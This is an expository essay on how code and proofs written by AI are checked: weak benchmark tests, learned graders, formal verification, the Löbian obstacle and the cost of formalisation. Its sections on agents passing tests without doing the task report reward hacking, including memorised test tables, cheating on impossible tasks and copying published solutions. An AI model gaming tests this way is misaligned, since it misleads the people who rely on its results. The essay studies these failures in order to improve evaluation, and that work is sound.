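Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark whose tasks come from real faults in open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of the fault, called an issue, and submits a set of code changes, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the developers' own repair, known as the gold patch. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for quality.

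Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 attack 49 of these tasks by writing patches that pass the tests without fixing the fault. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported that 14 of the tasks (28.6%) accepted such a patch. Rajan then compared the patches with the gold patches and found that on three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the correct fix, which lowered the figure to 22.4%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the figure rose to 57.8%.

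The higher figure overstates the danger in ordinary use. The attacker saw part of the gold patch, and without seeing any of it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. A patch also counted as wrong if it differed from the gold patch on any input Rajan tried, including inputs where the difference may not matter. On 21.8% of the tasks, the difference appeared on an input that the issue describes. None of these percentages is a false acceptance rate, because a task's tests may accept one wrong patch and still reject nearly all the others.

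Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked instead at what agents normally submit. They audited 4,487 submissions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each submission, an auditing agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote a new test for any that the submission seemed to miss. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the submission failed it, and a second agent confirmed, from the task description alone, that the task required what the test checked. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing submissions were wrong.

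| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Judged wrong | Success rate before audit | Success rate after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified agrees with an earlier study of three repair systems, which found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). The high figure for DeepSWE is more surprising, because its creators wrote its tests from scratch to avoid this weakness.

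This error rate is also disputed. Rajan checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two studies differ mainly in which behavioural differences they count as errors. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues judged wrong. Two models screened the 542 patches and agreed that 47 were wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47 as wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. Both studies relied on models for these judgements, so the true rate will remain uncertain until people examine a sample of the disputed patches.

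Training tasks have weak tests too. Developers usually include a task in a training set if its tests fail on the original code and pass on the gold patch. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that on nearly a third of the tasks that met this standard, a plausible but wrong patch still received full reward. Rajan examined 873 of the successful attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. A reviewing model classified 6.9% of them as wrong fixes. One of these fixes detected the random numbers in the test and returned answers from a table.

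### Tests that reject right code

Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but a test can also require a detail of the gold patch that is not in the task description. For example, a test might require one exact error message when any clear message would satisfy the task.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that writes extra tests to cover code the original tests never run and to catch plausible but wrong patches that those tests accept. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The team had first inspected all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, for 53 of them, revised or removed new tests that were tied to the gold patch's particular behaviour.

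Human-written tests have the same fault. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that advice, estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Many of the broken tasks had tests that enforced unstated details, or instructions that left out something the tests required. Human reviewers considered weak tests the main problem on 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in an automated review.

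Reading a test suite seems to reveal fewer weaknesses than trying to get wrong patches past it. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro for its second version, but when Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired tasks, a wrong patch passed the tests on 23 of them.

The largest count of overly strict tests comes from an audit of SWE-Gym, a training set, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). Two coding agents wrote patches that followed the task description but differed from the gold patch in some detail. The audit concluded that the tests would reject a correct fix on 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%).

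Models often write tests that reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones. Of the tests a model wrote to block Rajan's exploits, 61.9% failed on the gold patch. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both errors with 82,579 patches, and Rajan cites its finding that only 9.21% of model-written test suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. The benchmark labels a patch correct if it passes the official tests, so any mistakes in those tests can make its labels wrong.

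### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

An agent can pass tests with bad code because it misunderstood the task or because it set out to exploit the tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls both "unearned" passes, but counts one as a violation only if there is evidence of deliberate exploitation. Few studies make this distinction.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests that exercised each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measured

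$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the difference between the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a real compiler. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a small part of the variation. Letting the agents work for longer didn't reliably close the gap.

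Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which probably overstates the cheating. An agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would show the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many failures were honest.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives clearer evidence of cheating. Its tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 did so 54.0% of the time on one set of these tasks. For newer models on impossible coding problems, the web digest *Reward Hacking* reports cheating rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. Telling Mythos Preview not to cheat lowered its rate to 20.0%. These rates are for tasks that can't be solved honestly, and agents may cheat much less on tasks they can solve.

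Agents can also look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. When the benchmark's maintainers blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Better tests could not have caught the copying, because the copied code was correct.

### Graders that read code without running it

A learned grader doesn't need a working copy of the software, and it can detect faults in code that the tests never run. The grader in *R2E-Gym* (2025) takes a patch and the record of how the agent produced it, then estimates whether the patch is correct. Using either this grader or tests to choose among several patches raised the success rate.

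The tests and the grader had different weaknesses. Some tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The grader relied heavily on the agent's stated thoughts, which could lead it to approve a wrong patch. Withholding the agent's record didn't solve this, because the thoughts also contained useful information. A grader given only the patch was right about 68% of the time.

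A grader's error rate also depends on where the wrong code comes from. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tested a trained verifier on several sources:

| Source of the wrong code | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Planted errors of familiar kinds | 91.0% |
| Planted errors of new kinds | 84.0% |
| Variants from a generator left out of training | 79.0% |
| Natural mistakes by independent generators | 74.0% |

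Suppose one patch in ten is right and the verifier accepts every right patch. If it rejects 91% of wrong patches, 55% of the patches it accepts are right. If it rejects 74%, only 30% of those it accepts are right. A developer who measured the verifier only on planted errors would therefore expect far better results than it gives in use.

Rajan compared a language-model judge's predictions with the results of running the tests. The judge predicted whether a new test would catch a known wrong patch while accepting the gold patch. Execution gave a conclusive result for 61 of the judge's positive predictions, and 31 of those were correct. The judge also classified seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

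The judge's approvals were more accurate when combined with execution. Without any filter, 5 of its 19 checkable approvals were right. When Rajan first discarded the tests that failed on the gold patch, 26 of 42 were right. The remaining errors were tests that the wrong patch also passed, and running the tests on that patch exposed them too. Rajan concludes that graders should use execution wherever it can settle the question. A judge is still needed for other questions, such as whether a difference between two patches matters to the user.

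### Writing programs with proofs

In verified code generation, sometimes called vericoding, a model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. Dafny is a programming language made for such proofs. Its version of the sorting specification is:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
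```

Each `ensures` line gives a condition that must be true when the method finishes. The second uses multisets, collections that count repeats. Dafny translates the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver. If the solver cannot complete the proof, the programmer adds hints, such as a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through a loop.

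Verus does much the same for Rust programs. In Lean, users write both the program and the proof. Dafny and Verus often require less proof-writing, but their users have to trust the translation and the solver, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

The Lean benchmark CLEVER tests the whole process of writing verified code on 161 short problems. For each problem, an agent reads an English description, writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. The agent also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem.

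In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer agents on it. Over three rounds with different instructions, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems but proved equivalence to the reference for only 41.6%.

Most of that difference came from mistakes in the references. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 to be wrong, and the benchmark's authors accepted all 80 findings. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a function should return the largest number in any non-empty list. If the specification requires that the list is non-empty *and* that the result is its largest number, no program can satisfy it, because a program can't control whether the list it receives is empty.

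Other reference specifications were too weak, and proving programs correct didn't expose them. For 34 of the flawed references, Claude wrote a program and a valid proof that it met the wrong specification. Comparing two independently written specifications revealed more of the mistakes, but Lean can accept a proof that two unsatisfiable specifications are equivalent, because no program meets either one.

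Sosso and colleagues also let the agents prove programs against specifications the agents had written. They excluded four CLEVER problems with other defects, including two that depended on open conjectures, one of them Collatz. Claude Code produced a valid specification and a proved program for 151 of the remaining 157 problems, or 96.2%. The agents judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. CLEVER is therefore too easy a benchmark to distinguish the best current agents from one another, at least on functions of this size.

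Larger programs are harder to specify, and *Pre-QED* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is now choosing what to prove. One approach starts from fuzz harnesses, small programs that many projects already use to run their code on huge numbers of varied inputs. It turns each harness into a theorem that the compiled program never crashes, and an agent proves the theorem in Rocq. Each harness follows a fixed sequence of calls, so the theorem doesn't cover the same calls made in another order.

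The agents in *Pre-QED* therefore read a library's code and documentation to work out its rules, such as which calls must come first. They then build harnesses that allow call sequences of any length. The resulting theorems are harder to prove, and the paper releases them as open challenges for AI provers. An agent that takes the rules from the code could, however, mistake a bug for intended behaviour.

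### What a correctness proof leaves out

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x))=x.$$

Like the first sorting specification, this theorem is weaker than it looks, because two functions that left all data unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. lean-zip also has proofs about the compression method itself.

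The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems so that the agent wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. In more than 105 million runs on varied inputs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code.

It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A function there could reserve too little memory, so that the program wrote past the end of it. Attackers can sometimes use such a fault to take control of a program. The runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, for which nobody had proved any theorems. A malformed file could make it run out of memory and crash.

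The compiler is another layer that a proof may not cover. The same post describes an earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs. Random testing found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but found some in the unverified part.

Proofs can also extend towards the hardware. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project that uses many Claude Code agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, on the RISC-V processor design. The project has 1.6 million lines of Rocq. As with a proof in mathematics, people need to check only the main theorem and the definitions behind it, which here include a model of the processor. A real chip can depart from the model because of a design fault, or because heavy use of one row of memory flips bits in an adjacent row.

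A proof also can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a limit on running time. A sorting function could try every ordering of its input until it found one in ascending order. It would meet the full sorting specification, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which would take 77 years to check at a billion per second. A single test with a time limit would reject the function.

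## How much of a strong search each kind of check keeps

A powerful search may find a correct program or argument that it can't prove correct in a formal language, and a system that accepts only proofs has to discard it. Researchers ran into this problem more than a decade ago, when they tried to design AI systems that could safely rewrite their own code.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the suggester–verifier architecture. A suggester that may be very intelligent, but that nobody fully trusts, proposes an action for the agent's situation together with a formal proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes a default action, called the fallback, such as doing nothing.

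The proof has to show that the proposed action is at least as good as the fallback. Write o for what the agent has observed, a for the proposed action and d for the fallback. EU is expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theorem to prove is

$$EU(o,a)\geq EU(o,d).$$

If the theorems of its logic are true and its formal description of the world is right, the agent does at least as well in expectation as it would by always choosing the fallback, however clever or deceitful the suggester is.

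To keep this guarantee, the agent must reject good proposals that it can't prove. A proof may exist but be too long to find, or the argument may depend on facts that the formal description leaves out. If the suggester finds 100 real improvements and can prove 12 of them, the agent adopts only those 12. In the abstract of *Vingean Reflection*, printed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares call it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they had no better formal model of how an agent could reason about a successor smarter than itself.

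### Approving a successor

The loss is greater when the proposed action is to replace the agent with a new version. The agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, so it has to approve the successor on general grounds. The obvious argument is that the successor will also act only on proofs, so whatever it does will be acceptable. To make this argument inside its own theory T, the agent needs to prove, for the relevant statements φ, that

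$$\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,$$

where the left side means that φ has a proof in T. This looks harmless, but suppose φ is the statement 0 = 1. The formula then amounts to saying that T is consistent, which T can't prove about itself if Gödel's second theorem applies to it. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. It implies that T can prove the formula for a given φ only if T can already prove φ. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proofs only of things it could have proved without the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle.

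Simply adding the formula as an axiom makes T inconsistent and permits bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so it's fine to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

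One partial solution uses a stack of theories, each able to prove that the theorems of the one below it are true. An agent that starts with the seventh theory above the bottom can justify seven rewrites but no more. In another partial solution, each theory can prove that the theorems of the one above it are true, so the rewrites can continue forever. This works only for theorems of a restricted form, such as that the AI doesn't destroy the world within any given number of steps.

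Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related form of trust in higher-order logic, which HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use. Their strong assumption justified trusting one inner copy of the logic but no further step, so they added an extension that allows several steps.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post, describes a simpler version of the problem. A program must accept chocolate whenever somebody offers it, and must also decide whether to accept other programs as successors. If it requires a proof that every later program in the chain will accept chocolate, it can't approve even an exact copy of itself. The post proposes a weaker requirement, under which the program approves a successor if it can prove that the successor accepts chocolate and will approve only programs that come with the same kind of proof. The program can then approve its copy. The post's author calls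 this solution brittle, because the program still rejects a successor that merely looks for a proof that a suitable proof exists.

AI theorem provers mostly avoid the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the problem becomes much easier if the second agent can only prove theorems, not act. A generator that submits proofs to Lean is in this position. A developer can replace it with a far stronger model without proving anything about the new one, because the same kernel checks both models' proofs.

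This works even when the prover rewrites itself. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that may change their own code and organise their partial results in any way. Because some of the code they change is close to the scoring code, the system ignores their reports of success. A fixed program checks each proof again, rejects any that contain `sorry`, and reverts or rejects changes to protected files.

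The same obstacle arises when someone wants to replace the checker itself. For example, the proof that the checker con-leche is sound has to assume that its set theory is consistent.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) extends the suggester–verifier idea to running programs that modify their own programming language. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change and supplies evidence, and a small trusted gate accepts or rejects it. In the main example, the evidence is a Lean proof that everything the language could already do still gives the same result. The gate accepts a change that makes (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4 and rejects one that doubles every numerical answer. It would also reject a change that corrected a wrong answer, because the rule protects all existing behaviour.

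### Settling for probably correct

An agent that accepted proposals on strong evidence rather than proof could use many of the other 88 improvements. It could also approve a successor it judged 99.9% likely to behave well, since that judgement doesn't require the agent's theory to prove its own consistency.

The errors add up over a chain of successors, though. If each replacement keeps the original goal with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 replacements is only 37%. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggested letting the permitted risk shrink at each step. If εₙ is the risk at step n, the chance of surviving every step is

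$$\prod_n(1-\varepsilon_n).$$

If the risk is 0.5% at the first replacement and halves at each one after that, the chance of avoiding failure stays above 99% forever. But by the tenth replacement, the permitted risk is about one in 100,000, so the agent would have to judge its successors more and more accurately as they became harder to understand.

The post's author replied by asking why anyone should trust the probabilities in the first place. For instance, a learned verifier's measured error rates may not hold for an untrusted suggester. Fallenstein and Soares also note that using probabilities doesn't automatically remove the paradoxes. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it turned out to have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

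### Strength kept and errors made

The trade-off is easier to measure for theorem proving. The strength a check keeps is the probability that the system ends with a correct accepted answer within a given budget. Evaluations need to report this alongside the probability that the system ends with a wrong accepted answer, since a verifier that accepts everything can look strong on easy problems. In the remaining cases, the system returns no answer.

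Suppose a generator makes up to 10,000 attempts at a theorem, and each attempt independently has a 0.03% chance of producing a proof that Lean accepts. The probability of success is

$$1-(1-0.0003)^{10{,}000}\approx 95\%,$$

and with a sound checker and the right formal statement, the probability of a wrong answer is zero.

Now suppose the same generator answers the harder problem from the earlier sampling example in ordinary language, and the learned verifier from that example checks its candidates. One candidate in 1,000 is right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right candidates and 1% of wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted candidates are right.

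| Attempts allowed | Lean: right | Lean: wrong | Learned verifier: right | Learned verifier: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 0 | 6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0 | 9% | 91% |

If the Lean route finds correct arguments at the same rate, it gets a usable result from only three in ten of them. This loss matters a great deal with 100 attempts but hardly at all with 10,000, when the generator produces about ten correct arguments and needs to formalise only one. The learned verifier accepts far more of the correct arguments, but it usually ends the search within the first hundred or so attempts by accepting a wrong one, so it is ahead of the Lean route only up to about 290 attempts.

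Different assumptions can reverse the result. Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the original example, except the fifth, which changes both the difficulty and the budget.

| Assumption | Lean: right | Learned verifier: right | Learned verifier: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, 10,000 attempts | 95% | 9% | 91% |
| The learned verifier accepts only 1 wrong candidate in 100,000 | 95% | 99% | 1% |
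| Each Lean attempt costs ten times as much, with the same total budget | 26% | 9% | 91% |
| Only 1 correct argument in 1,000 can be formalised | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| One candidate in ten is right, with ten attempts | 26% | 61% | 6% |
| The problem has no formal statement | 0 | 9% | 91% |

To match Lean's 95% in the original example, the learned verifier could accept at most about one wrong candidate in 20,000. On the easier problem in the fifth row, it is much more useful even with its original error rate, and some users would accept the 6% chance of a wrong answer. All these figures assume independent attempts, and a generator that repeats the same mistake would do worse with either kind of check.

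The two checks work better together than the table suggests. Suppose the system writes 10,000 arguments in ordinary language and tries to formalise only those that the learned verifier accepts. About 109 arguments pass, of which nine or ten are right. If right arguments still lead to a Lean proof three times in ten, the chance of success is 94%, with no wrong answers. That is less than one percentage point below the chance when the system tries to formalise all 10,000, and it takes about 1% as many attempts. This is a good reason to use a learned verifier as a filter, even if most of the arguments it accepts are wrong.

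### Contest results

We don't know these probabilities for real systems, but contests let us compare formal and ordinary-language systems on the same problems. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the best systems of each kind did about equally well.

| System | Language of its proofs | Result at IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | ordinary language | five of six problems, 35 points out of 42 |
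| OpenAI's experimental model | ordinary language | gold-medal standard |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean | five of six problems |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean | four of six problems, silver-medal standard |

The Lean results come from Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. The total of five usually reported for Seed-Prover that year apparently includes a problem it solved after the contest. Requiring Lean therefore did not reduce the number of complete solutions the best systems produced on these problems.

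The working conditions weren't equal, however. People had to do part of the work for the Lean systems by rewriting the questions to suit them. OpenAI's model read the official questions, as quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, and worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Google's formal systems had needed two to three days a year earlier, according to Google DeepMind (2025), but some of that difference reflects a year of progress in the models rather than the use of formal proofs.

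Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, said that the organisers invited the company to enter a Lean version of the contest about two months beforehand. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning "without the constraints of Lean".

At the 2026 Olympiad, NVIDIA's ordinary-language system submitted four correct solutions and two substantially wrong ones. Submitting a wrong solution is sensible at an Olympiad because there is no penalty for it. A Lean system that failed on the same two problems would have had nothing to submit for them and scored only two points less.

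DeepSeekMath-V2 and the best Lean systems all scored at or near the maximum on recent Putnam exams, though in different years. Scores this high leave little room for a difference between the two methods to appear.

Contest problems are also unusually well suited to formal provers because they're short, they rarely need definitions that Lean's library lacks, and people are willing to translate them into Lean.

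### Research problems in ordinary language

Research mathematics is a harder test. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Wrong answers lost points, so a system had an incentive to return nothing when its confidence in a solution was low.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven of the ten for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. In the previous round, each solved two fewer problems and cost more, $117 for the OpenAI model and $3,200 for ProofCouncil. Used directly, the model now costs about $5 per solved problem, while ProofCouncil's two extra problems cost over $900 each.

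An open-weight system based on the model Kimi K3 spent about $2,000 on these problems, more than ProofCouncil did, but every solution it submitted had major errors.

These costs do not include grading. Thirty experts met for two days to grade at most 50 solutions, more than one expert-day per solution. They graded exposition and citations as well as correctness, but checking correctness alone would still have required careful reading. At least one system solved each problem correctly, but without the graders nobody would have known which solution to choose.

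No formal system took the same test, so we can't tell from the results how many of the nine solutions would have remained if Lean proofs had been required. The results still set a high standard for any such system. AlphaProof Nexus cost a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem it solved, but comparing the costs would be unfair because those problems were open and First Proof's already had solutions.

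### The cost of formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest published measurement of how much effort formalisation takes comes from the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's agents wrote in 11 days. The mathematics was already known, so nearly all of the effort went into formalising it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents wrote about six billion output tokens, using an internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At $50 per million tokens, that output would cost $300,000, excluding the tokens the agents read.

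Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995, runs to 129 pages. The Lean version has about 100,000 lines for each of those pages and is more than five times the size of Mathlib. This ratio overstates the work of translating one page, because Wiles could cite earlier results and the agents had to prove many of them too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. Each theorem took an average of about 200,000 tokens of output. About 2.5 million of the Lean lines are boilerplate that the software generated automatically.

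The argument relies on deep theorems by Barry Mazur, Ken Ribet and others, and the agents saved work by formalising only the special cases that apply to Fermat's equation. A mathematician who needs the general version of one of these theorems will have to formalise more.

More computing power alone wasn't enough. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared map of how statements depend on each other. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compiling, and describes each statement in ordinary language so other agents can find and reuse it.

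Informal judgement guided much of the work. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones this way. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma marked as a few days' work depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated at months. The agents' forecasts could also be much too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed one to three more weeks for Mazur's theorem in their shared plan, but they finished the part they needed that evening.

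The finished proof also takes a lot of computing resources to compile, and Buzzard's own computer couldn't do it. Most of the code is machine-written, and Anthropic says it isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Buzzard nevertheless thinks AI-written formal mathematics is now robust enough for other work to build on.

Checking such a proof by hand also takes a lot of time and effort. Wiles presented his first version in June 1993, and about two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it, working partly with his former student Richard Taylor. Formalisation would have exposed the same gap, since Lean doesn't accept an argument with a missing step.

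### How fast the cost is falling

Before the 11-day run, mathematicians had expected formalising Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Buzzard had started a community project to do it in 2024, and the plan for its first phase alone is 86 pages long. A smaller experiment suggests that formalisation is also becoming affordable outside large companies. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, and the agents finished in three days.

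Anthropic chose both examples, and mathematicians have studied proofs of both theorems for decades. A new argument may be incomplete or wrong in places, so the prover has to repair it as well as translate it. The agents may find some of those repairs themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude now often writes Lean alongside its new results and uses the partial proofs to test whether it's on the right track.

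Missing definitions, such as those needed for the Hodge conjecture, remain a separate cost. A system can write them quickly, but people still have to check them, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that work. Checking will therefore probably make up a growing share of the total cost.

Sometimes a formal check keeps a result that would otherwise be lost because its proof is nearly impossible to referee by hand.

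### Questions with no formal statement

Many questions can't be stated formally, such as whether a report is fair to both sides of a dispute or whether a new bridge design will be pleasant to walk across. A proof checker can't accept any answer to these questions as they stand, so a system that requires formal proof gets no benefit from a strong search on them.

Part of such a problem may still be formal. An engineer can prove that a bridge's control software never sends a certain command, but not that the sensors are accurate, because that depends on the physical world. Fallenstein and Soares similarly thought formal logic was a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment but a natural one for reasoning about a future agent's source code.

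Even in mathematics, a kernel can't check everything readers want. It can establish that a result is true, but not whether somebody else proved it first or whether a reader could follow the explanation. First Proof's graders found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores in an assessment that found exposition generally weak.

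For these questions, the alternatives are human judgement, a learned verifier and weaker mechanical evidence. Amin allows for the last by letting the gate require a record of a test run or a type check when a full proof isn't available. Such evidence can rule out some bad proposals, but it doesn't show that the rest are good. The designer then has to decide how many wrong answers to tolerate, because no gate setting will exclude them all and still let useful answers through.
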